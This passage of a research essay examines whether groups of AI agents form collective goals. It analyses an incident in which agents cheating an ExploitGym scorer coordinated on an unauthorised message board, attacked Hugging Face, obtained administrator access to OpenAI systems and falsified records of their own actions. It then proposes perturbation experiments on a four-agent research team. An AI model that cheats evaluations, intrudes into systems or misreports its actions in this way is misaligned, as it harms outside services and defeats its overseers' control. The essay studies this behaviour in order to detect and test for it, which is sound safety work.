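| Date | Change | Prediction of a collective goal | Prediction of many similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI erases the first board | Members find one another again and resume their joint work | Contact stops until agents again have a reason to seek help |
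| July 8 | A new board appears | Its founder looks for the old board or builds on its work | Several agents invent boards independently |
| July 9 | One coordinator hands over to another | The joint work continues, whatever task the successor has | A successor uses the notes because they help with its own task |
| July 12 | The main coordinators and many other agents stop | Others take over and the joint work recovers | The joint work shrinks and agents return to their own tasks |
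| July 13 | Hugging Face closes the agents' access | The group moves its effort to another route | Each agent retries, waits or gives up |

### The board that came back

Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, according to OpenAI's technical report. By July 4, their heavy activity had brought down the internal service they were using. OpenAI replaced the service on July 6, which erased every message, and began launching new agents on July 7. The interruption was a poor test of whether a group would reassemble, because the later agents were not the original ones.

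By the afternoon of July 8, some of the new agents were exchanging messages. Late that evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started a second board elsewhere, which became the main one. The agent did not know about the afternoon's board, and nothing was left of the erased one for it to read. In its first message, it asked for help with a task it had found impossible.

The new agents invented a message board at least twice in one day. They also invented personal mailboxes twice. One agent set up a mailbox on July 9, and nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently without having seen the first, and this time others copied it. We would expect copies of one model to invent the same thing independently, but the copying that followed depended on contact between agents.

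The new agents may also have inherited a habit of using improvised channels. OpenAI reports that it trained the main model while agents had an unauthorised board, and that the training rewarded the use of such channels. Erasing the board's messages would not have removed this habit, because it would be stored in the model's weights. To measure this effect, OpenAI would have had to run the same tasks with a version of the model from before May.

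William Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers another explanation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). He argues that anything that destroys groups of agents will tend to spare the most persistent ones, and he cites the return of the board as an example. But this kind of selection requires some groups to survive, and there is no evidence that any group survived the wipe, although the model did. His argument works better for the longer term, since accounts of the incident may end up in the training data of future models.

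### A successor and a stand-in

About ten hours after the main board began, a newcomer with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder decided that the newcomer should take over the research and sent it a file of findings. The newcomer used the findings to skip checks the founder had already made, then began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

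The handover shows that a project could outlast the agent that started it. But the successor had exactly the same task, so it would have had reason to use the notes even if it was pursuing only its own score. The founder was also still running, so it could have benefited from any trick the successor found. A handover to an agent with a different task would be better evidence of a collective goal.

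A smaller episode is closer to what we would expect from a team with a collective goal. One team had agreed that only one member, B, could change a shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped replying. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the restored file unchanged. D had filled in for B while respecting the team's rules. But D also individually wanted the project to succeed, and this is one anecdote from more than 70,000 messages and files.

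### The coordinators disappear

By July 11, attacking Hugging Face had become the main activity on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which.

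Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The investigators suggest this was because so many agents had gone and because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. But OpenAI lists further intrusions later on July 12 and on July 13, and by then an agent called CDA23 was coordinating others. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents also began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of July 13, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

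If the agents had a collective goal, we would expect a new coordinator to emerge. But we don't know whether CDA23 stepped in because the others had gone or had been giving orders all along. The fall in activity is just as ambiguous, because activity would fall when some agents stopped even if the rest carried on as before. Suppose 500 agents were each sending two messages an hour about the attack, and 300 of them stopped. If the other 200 carried on as before, the total would fall from 1,000 messages an hour to 400. A lasting fall to 150 would suggest that the remaining agents had depended on the coordinators, while a fall to 150 followed by a return to 400 would suggest that the group had repaired itself. The published analysis does not make this comparison.

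### After Hugging Face closed the door

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Some of them assumed that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. One checked that its access no longer worked and told the board, although it no longer needed the access itself. The same day, many agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access there.

This could be a group changing its method while keeping the same goal. But agents had been working on OpenAI's systems since before the attack, so they may have resumed an old project. It is also unclear whether they returned to those systems before or after they lost access. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the time of each action from clues in the transcripts. In a check, most of their estimates were accurate to within a minute, but some may be hours off.

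On July 19, agents running on a different research model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages. The leftover files were enough for this to happen without any group persisting through the interruption. An experimenter who replaces every agent in a team but keeps its shared folder has therefore not started afresh.

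### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. A successful experiment would send information about the scorer to the board, often after the volunteer had finished and could no longer use it. One agent wrote that taking part would be altruistic. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to keep their promises.

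Many volunteers had little to lose, because they believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. A volunteer's expected loss is its chance of passing if it stays out, multiplied by the chance that the experiment ruins its run. In a hypothetical experiment with a 90% chance of ruining a run, an agent with a 2% chance of passing would lose 1.8 percentage points by volunteering, while an agent with a 60% chance would lose 54. The first agent would volunteer if it cared even slightly about the others' success, but only a strong commitment to the group would explain the second agent volunteering.

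The individual cases mostly look like the first. An agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, then agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that proposed one kind of experiment later prepared a version of its own, but dismantled it minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. If the group's goal had overridden the members' own, that agent should have gone ahead. Wijk and colleagues do not report how often agents with good prospects volunteered, which would be the most useful number here.

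The reasons agents gave for joining the attack also suggest that their own tasks came first. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 25 were following an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Each agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

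The agents sometimes restrained one another, but they applied their rules for acting together unevenly. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent first. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

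### Impossible tasks and training to cooperate

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model tested by OpenAI has ever solved. Many of these 198 are probably impossible to solve in the intended way. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((93 / 198) / (7 / 700)). Agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

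This favours the explanation that many similar agents had similar tasks. An agent with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, came across others doing the same, and found that one general trick would help them all. But the two researchers who had to choose the same archive also had identical interests, and that was not enough to make them a collective agent.

Training can explain much of the mutual help. OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the model extended this habit to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced their use. The developers did not intend this. Anderson points out that copies of Claude Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs during the AISI incident, so the tendency is not limited to one company. However, Anthropic may well use similar training.

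In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and system prompt of its public products could reduce the rate at which models compromised outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. As in the shutdown experiments, changing the instructions can almost remove the behaviour. These tests did not recreate the message board, so we don't know whether agents would still follow such a prompt after hundreds of others had urged them not to.

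### Two readings of the swarm

Anderson offers two explanations for why the agents behaved worse together. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may itself be an agent that is less aligned with its developers' wishes than its members are. He regards the two as overlapping, but they imply different results. If contact corrupts individuals, a newcomer that reads a saved copy of the board should misbehave even when no other agents are there to reply. If the swarm is the agent, the misbehaviour should depend on live members that adjust to one another.

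The incident fits the first reading better. Agents joined the attack soon after reading about it, and one that knew it was out of bounds continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Anderson adds that these agents may have been easy to persuade, since most had found the board while trying to cheat. He also expects swarms to drift towards more ambitious goals, but concedes that this one kept to the modest goal of passing its test, which its members already had when they joined.

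The investigation's limits affect both readings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have overstated how well the original agents coordinated. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the investigators found only small tests of this. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, so nobody could question it or rerun any part of the incident.

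The choice of transcripts is a bigger problem for our question. Nearly all of them came from agents that had used the board or taken part in the attack, so there was no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board. Such a group would show how much of the cheating depended on other agents.

### The people behind Moltbook's agents

No human operators told OpenAI's agents what to write on the board, but every agent on Moltbook had an owner who could tell it what to post. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents could post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence. Human steering is the main rival explanation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts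 that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by its timing. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the forum and perhaps post. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person will prompt it at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

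CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

For example, an agent whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its CoV is 0.18. Another with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.78, so its CoV is 1.44. Li counted accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

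Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were in between. The other 82% of all Moltbook accounts had posted too little to classify. The accounts that looked autonomous were only 2.7% of the total, and we know nothing about the timing of most agents' posts.

An agent can post at irregular intervals without human involvement. OpenClaw wakes the agent, but the agent decides whether to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its expected CoV is √(1 − p), so it must post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71 and falls into the middle group, even if no person ever intervenes.

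### What the shutdown can tell us

On January 31, a security breach forced Moltbook offline. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated times (17:35 on January 31 and 13:25 on February 3) are about 68 hours apart. The platform had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing. Li takes this as confirmation that the timing measure works, because agents that depended on people came back first.

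The order of return cannot show this, because no agent could come back until a person reconnected it. Two agents that nobody ever prompts could return a day apart only because one owner reconnected an agent after an hour and the other didn't notice the outage until the next day. The interruption could have shown what autonomous agents do afterward only if the platform had left their logins valid. Li's paper also contradicts itself on this point, because another passage attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to agents that resumed without waiting for their owners.

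The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with 68 hours between the two runs, it would have 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. Those gaps have a mean of 7.4 hours, a standard deviation of 14.3 hours and a CoV of 1.9, so a perfectly regular agent would count as strongly human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, most accounts that returned straight after the restart would look irregular no matter who ran them.

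Li's figures are consistent with this problem. In a window of a few days just after the restart, which excludes the long gap, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous, as did 39.3% in a window a few days later. These shares may be higher than 15.3% partly because any account looks more regular over a short period. Even so, the 54.8% is better read as the share of accounts with irregular timing than as the share that people were steering.

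### Where the viral episodes began

Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of these accounts clearly looked autonomous. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account in the middle group, but such content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the restart, which Li attributes to the loss of human effort. Talk of "my human" followed a suggestion in the platform's own instructions, and the origin of claims about a secret language is unclear.

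That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of accounts look autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none of them 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The fall after the restart is also ambiguous, because interest in a new topic often fades. Use of "my human" fell by a factor of 3.9, a larger drop than for three of the four themes that Li attributes to people, even though the platform had suggested the phrase to every agent.

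Other evidence of human steering does not depend on the timing measure. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to February 5, nearly all on a single day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that activity on Moltbook rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of shared control. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same message 2,411 times.

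Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the religion and the talk of governance as spontaneous. They identified these themes by keyword, so they could not tell who had the idea. In their own list of top posts, the four with the highest scores on the platform all pushed anti-human themes or urged agents to break free of their guidelines, and three came from accounts in Li's group of four coordinated commenters. An observer who saw only the scores could have concluded that thousands of agents wanted liberation.

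### Contact without influence

If Moltbook's agents had developed a goal of their own, they should at least have influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such influence in the content of the posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure the distance between any two posts.

They first asked whether agents learned from votes. For each block of, for example, ten posts by an agent, they found the most and least popular 30% and checked whether the next block moved towards the popular ones. The score is the increase in distance from the unpopular posts minus the increase in distance from the popular ones. An agent that moves 0.04 away from its unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to its popular ones scores 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. The actual scores centred on zero and looked the same when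 the researchers shuffled the votes.

Commenting on a post also had no visible effect on an agent's own later posts, which became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. After the first few days, attention was spread over many agents. Only a handful stood out on any given day, and they changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents adapt to a society. However, they assume that no humans were involved, which is hard to accept given the evidence of human steering. If an owner keeps telling an agent to promote the same cryptocurrency, the agent will ignore its votes for reasons unrelated to how agents influence one another. The measure would also miss a division of labour, in which agents respond to one another by writing about different things. It might therefore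 have detected no influence among some of the best-coordinated agents in OpenAI's incident.

Moltbook had many times more agents than OpenAI's group, but they had no common task. OpenAI's agents faced the same obstacle and ran on the same model, which had been trained to collaborate, and they were dividing up work within a day. We can't tell which difference mattered most, because the groups differed in all these ways at once.

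### Interruptions that spare some of the agents

An unplanned interruption is closest to an experiment when its cause is unrelated to the agents' behaviour and it leaves some agents unaffected for comparison. Most of the interruptions here don't meet one or both conditions. The agents' activity caused the outage that led OpenAI to erase the first board, Hugging Face cut off access because of the attack, and the Moltbook reset affected every account.

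Neither company treated the most promising case as an interruption of the group. During the July incident, the software environments in which OpenAI's agents worked sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, mostly in waves on July 9 and around midnight on July 10. Each reset erased the agent's recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it did not remember sending. Others began saving their notes on the board in case they lost their memory too.

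Researchers could compare agents that lost their memory with agents that did not, over the same hours. Suppose the first set spent 60% of its actions on joint projects before a reset and 50% afterwards, while the second went from 62% to 58%. The first set's share fell by 10 percentage points and the second's by 4, so the memory loss would account for 6 points of the first set's decline. If agents quickly reread the board and returned to the work that others had assigned them, the group would be keeping its members on a joint project they had forgotten. If they went back to their own tasks until they happened to read the board again, their separate goals would be enough to explain their behavior.

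Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and OpenAI withheld the number and details of the resets. There is also weak evidence that the agents' tampering triggered some of the resets, and those would have to be left out of the comparison.

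## Designing a test for one team and moving it to a system in use

The interruptions of 2026 had no matched runs, so we could only guess what the agents would have done uninterrupted. With the team of four, an experimenter can repeat a task with and without each disturbance as often as the budget allows, and knows every instruction the agents received. A system that people depend on is harder to disturb, and the experimenter may not know which goal to look for.

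### The candidate goal and its rivals

The experimenter writes down the candidate goal before the first run. Here the goal is for the planner, the two researchers and the checker to adjust to one another in whatever way keeps the report's citations correct, even when none of their instructions call for it. The last condition is necessary because the user asked for correct citations, so a team that only produces them is doing what it was asked to do.

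The experimenter also writes down the rival explanations, such as the planner's assigned goal, a spare path, a local habit, or another aim the team might have, like getting the checker's approval with as little rework as possible. For each disturbance, the experimenter notes what every explanation predicts, ideally as a rate. For example, the explanation based on a collective goal might predict that another agent takes over from a missing planner in 60% of runs, while the one based on the planner's assigned goal might predict 5%. An explanation that fits every possible result is useless here, for the same reason that Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial agents.

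The end state must be easy to check. The experimenter prepares research questions, each with 20 facts that a good answer should contain. Every fact appears in a document that is both in the archive and on its publisher's website. A report's score is the percentage of the 20 facts that it states with a correct citation. A run succeeds if its report scores at least 50% and cites no invented source. Whoever marks the reports should not know which runs were disturbed.

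The clean runs pass through the same interception equipment as the others, set to change nothing. Comparing one batch of clean runs with another is also useful, because any difference between them is noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), agents attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times in each of several set-ups. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word, so matched runs don't follow the same path even though they share their settings.

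### Six disturbances

| Change | Result that would count against a collective goal |
|---|---|
| Close the part of the archive that one researcher needs | The other researcher finishes its own half and leaves its colleague to cope alone |
| Replace the page reader with one that returns summaries, some of them wrong | A researcher that notices an error goes back to the original pages but doesn't warn the others |
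| Remove one researcher | Nobody covers its half of the question, or only the planner reassigns the work |
| Remove the planner | Work stops, although the others are able to assemble a report |
| Reword the prompts without changing the request | The agents help one another under one wording and not under the others |
| Tell the planner midway that the user no longer wants sources | The other agents stop looking for sources as soon as the planner passes this on |

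Closing part of the archive tests whether two researcher agents share a goal or each have their own. An agent with only its own assignment will look elsewhere for its own documents. If the two share a goal, a colleague with time to spare should take over some of the search without an order from the planner. Before this test, the experimenter checks whether a researcher agent working alone can find the missing documents.

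Agents with the new page reader can still get the original pages through a download tool. Warning the other agents would support the collective goal, but some models may report every problem they find out of habit. In a control condition, only one researcher agent has the new reader and it knows this, so a warning would help nobody. If it sends one anyway, habit is enough to explain the warnings outside the control.

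When a researcher agent disappears, the planner's assignment gives it a reason to redistribute the work. It would be more informative if the checker began to search for the missing facts, because its prompt only asks it to check. When the test removes the planner, the software that starts the agents and delivers their messages has to keep running.

The checker can also make a team fail by rejecting results that are already good enough. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as over-rejection, in which a verifier puts its role above the overall task. If disturbed runs fail because the checker sends back sound drafts, its assigned role predicts its behaviour better than the team's goal does.

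For the rewording, half of the runs use a different paraphrase for each agent.

The midway change is the hardest to interpret. If every agent follows the planner's new instructions, the planner's assignment explains the result. If the researcher agents keep adding sources, they may be acting on old text. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that instructions a user has withdrawn continue to influence models. The average score on their tasks fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. But models differ. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal of their simulated investment firm after 15 steps, the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models adopted the new goal immediately. The experimenter should therefore update the prompts of all four agents in some of the runs, and give a single agent the same change of goal for comparison.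 If the single agent also keeps following the old request, the team's persistence doesn't need a group-level explanation.

Disturbing one thing at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, replayed failed runs of a four-agent team and looked for changes that would have rescued them. Changing single events missed the cases that needed two changes together. In the team of four, closing the archive or removing a researcher might do little damage alone, because the archive and the researcher can each make up for the loss of the other. It would make sense to add a condition that does both.

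### Adjusting for what the team can still do

A team with one researcher will usually write a worse report than a team with two, whatever its goal. Everitt and colleagues' formula for single agents can correct for this if the experimenter estimates what the smaller team can achieve. To make that estimate, the experimenter tests each agent separately on its part of the work. A researcher looks for a source for one fact, the planner assembles a report from complete notes, and the checker judges single citations. A simulation then combines these results to estimate the score of a team that does every step as well as its members can.

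Here are some invented figures. Agents that picked sources at random would score 20, which is four of the 20 facts. The full team scores 60 and could attain 80:

GD = (60 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 40 / 60 = 0.67

After the removal of one researcher, the team scores 45 and could attain 60:

GD = (45 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 25 / 40 = 0.63

The score fell by a quarter, from 60 to 45, while goal-directedness fell by about 6%, so the team mostly lost ability. Using the old attainable score of 80 would have given a goal-directedness of 25 / 60, or 0.42.

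The correction depends on an accurate estimate of what the smaller team can attain. If the team could attain 55, its goal-directedness would be 0.71, and if it could attain 65, 0.56. An error of five points in either direction therefore shifts the result by more than the change the experimenter was trying to measure. The simulation may also overestimate what a team can attain, because it leaves out the information that agents lose in their messages. A low value may then reflect poor communication. A planner with three obedient assistants could score just as well as a team with a collective goal, so a high value does not establish whose goal it is.

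### How many runs

Suppose the clean team succeeds in 80% of runs, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a fall to 65%. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). These two requirements correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula, and 0.725 is the average of the two success rates:

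n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.15² ≈ 138

The experimenter needs about 138 runs in each condition. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a simpler rule, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. The average variance here is 0.194, so the rule also gives 16 × 0.194 / 0.0225 ≈ 138. With six disturbances and one set of clean runs, the experiment takes 966 runs. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple that number.

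If all 138 runs use one research question, the result might hold only for that question. Running 46 questions three times each is better, but runs on the same question tend to have similar results. If their correlation is 0.3, the 138 runs provide only as much information as about 86 independent runs (138 / (1 + 2 × 0.3)). Where possible, the experimenter should use a new question for each run and give the same questions to the clean and the disturbed team.

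Matching the questions also allows a stronger test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired results that are either a pass or a fail. For example, imagine 140 questions with these results:

| | Disturbed team succeeds | Disturbed team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean team succeeds | 84 | 28 |
| Clean team fails | 7 | 21 |

The clean team succeeded on 112 questions (80%) and the disturbed team on 91 (65%). McNemar's test excludes the 105 questions on which both teams succeeded or both failed, because they contain no information about the difference. On the other 35, only one team succeeded, and it was the clean team on 28 of them. If the disturbance had no effect, we would expect about half, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

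Testing six disturbances also makes a false finding more likely. If none of them had an effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by six, which raises the requirement from 138 runs per condition to about 214. Holm's method, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* uses, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.600, only the first two disturbances would count as having an effect, although four of the values are below 0.05.

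The hypothesis that a team has a collective goal often predicts that a disturbance will make little difference, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that. If each team succeeds in 80% of its 138 unpaired runs, the true difference could still be about nine percentage points in either direction. The experimenter has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none.

### When nobody has named the goal

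In a system that people already use, there may be no candidate goal to write down, and the logs contain so many patterns that some will look like goals by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shows how easily this happens in a related problem, the search for features of a task that make language models fail. The researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. In one of their settings, the search still found at least one pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles. Checking each finding on data not used in the search reduced this to 8.4%. An investigator could likewise look for candidate goals in half of the system's logs, check them on the other half, and disturb the system only to test the candidates that pass.

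MacDermott and colleagues extended their measure of goal-directedness to unknown goals. The researcher chooses a set of variables, such as the number of rejected drafts and the length of the report, and the measure covers every goal that depends only on those variables. The researcher doesn't have to guess the exact goal, but still has to guess which variables it depends on.

In theory, experiments can identify an agent's unknown goal completely. According to Arghal and colleagues, this requires an observer who sees everything and can place the agent in any environment, and an agent that pursues its goal perfectly and carries it over perfectly to new environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In practice, the investigator can only rank the candidate goals that somebody has thought of, and needs a way to disturb the system without endangering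 the people who rely on it.

### Replaying a saved run

One safe way to run such a test is to save the state of a run, restore it later, change one thing and let the agents continue. The experimenter could return to the moment before the planner dropped a researcher's notes, attribute the same notes to the other researcher, and see whether the planner keeps them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should run this kind of test, because a transcript can show only that two things occurred together.

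A restored run may not reproduce the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Researchers therefore need a control in which they restore the run, change nothing and compare it with the original.

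Language models add variation of their own. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. When they reran the same tasks from the start, the same failure occurred 68% of the time. When they replayed the recorded run up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, it occurred 81% of the time. So even with replay, about one failure in five did not recur, although nobody had changed anything. If an experimenter removes the planner from one replayed run and the failure disappears, they have therefore learned very little about whether the planner caused it.

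OpenAI uses replay on a much larger scale to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. This largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. Another model classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. However, one kind, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted.

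For a group goal, the main drawback of this method is that it regenerates only one reply, while agents need many turns to adjust to one another. In a longer replay, the agents may soon make tool calls that nobody made in the recorded run, so there is no recorded response to return. For software tasks, Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls. The invented responses were good enough that a model trying to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

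A disturbance may itself make agents suspect a test, even if everything else is realistic. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply mentions tool errors as a situation in which models raise the possibility that they are being tested. A closed archive is such an error, so the experimenter should make it match the ordinary outages in the logs.

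### Running a copy beside the original

A parallel copy of the team receives the same live requests as the real team, but only the real team's report goes to the user, so no user receives a damaged report. With two copies, the experimenter can disturb one and leave the other alone, which provides the matched runs that a live system otherwise lacks.

The copy loses the effects of its actions. If a researcher agent writes to a librarian for a missing document, the message must not go out, so no reply will come. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this limit at Nubank, a digital bank that tests its customer-service agents in simulation. In these tests, tools that would change something return made-up responses in the correct format. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, but the tests don't cover delays, lasting changes to stored data or other side effects.

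Connecting the copy to real services restores some of this realism, but the test can then disrupt those services. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests new versions of its recommendation software by sending them recorded requests. Some of the software's calls go to services that real users depend on. In one case, the replayed requests repeatedly triggered a hidden bug in a shared service, and its machines began to crash and restart. The engineers needed time to find the cause because the crashes happened in a different service from the one they were testing.

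Meta now gives the experiments separate copies of the shared services where it can. Elsewhere, it restricts an experiment to a few machines, and monitors stop the experiment if a shared service stays unhealthy. Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. They react only after several bad readings in a row, so they can limit gradual damage but can't prevent immediate damage. This limitation matters even more for language-model agents, which can send an email or delete a file in a single step. Notes that a copy of the team leaves in the shared folder could also influence the original team.

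### Interrupting the real system

Chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered, is the practice of deliberately causing failures in a working system, or one much like it, to see whether it can cope. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025) proposes adapting it to groups of language-model agents. *ChaosEater* (2025), which uses language models to automate chaos engineering, recommends that experiments ideally take place in the real system, with careful control of how far the damage can spread.

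During a planned interruption, the users respond, the tools have real effects, and the agents have their full history, all of which replays and copies lose. If the experimenter chooses the interrupted teams at random, the experiment also gives a fair comparison, which neither Moltbook's shutdown nor the end of OpenAI's coordinators provided. For example, a company with 400 report teams could close the archive to 20 randomly chosen teams for an hour and compare them with the other 380. But the teams will be working on different questions, so the comparison is noisier than in the laboratory, and nobody can repeat the same hour.

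Experiments on a system in use can harm its users. If an interruption lowers the success rate from 80% to 65%, 138 live runs will produce about 21 additional bad reports, and someone may base a medical or legal decision on one of them. The company could have an undisturbed team redo each report before the user sees it, but then it couldn't measure how users respond. At the least, it should ask users for permission, leave out urgent work, and stop the experiment if the number of bad reports reaches a preset limit.

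| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from a saved state | The real history up to the change | Anything the snapshot omits, and tool responses that nobody recorded |
| Parallel copy | Current, real tasks and a matched control | Real consequences and other people's reactions |
| Planned interruption | Users, tools and history | Exact repetition, and safety for users |
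| Staged release | Early warnings while few people are exposed | Conditions that occur only at full scale |

### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release combines these methods. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend four stages. Agents run first in simplified scenarios, then in a realistic but isolated environment, then in a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally in full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes more people to possible harm, and a result that disagrees with the previous stage is a reason to stop and investigate.

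For the team of four, the six disturbances belong in the isolated environment. The pilot could repeat the mildest, such as closing part of the archive, with a person reading every report. Reid and colleagues note that the extra oversight in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less. For example, if the planner can always ask a human, the other agents have no need to take over.

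Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the company should prepare for 10%. The less the simulation resembles real use, the larger the factor should be, but they give no way to calculate it. Multiplying also doesn't help with a failure that never occurred in the simulation, because its measured rate is zero. They therefore warn against treating the absence of a failure as evidence that it can't happen, and prefer deliberate disturbances to many repetitions under normal conditions. They focus mainly on unreliable agents and say little about agents with goals of their own, but the stages would suit both.

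### Two weeks with live agents

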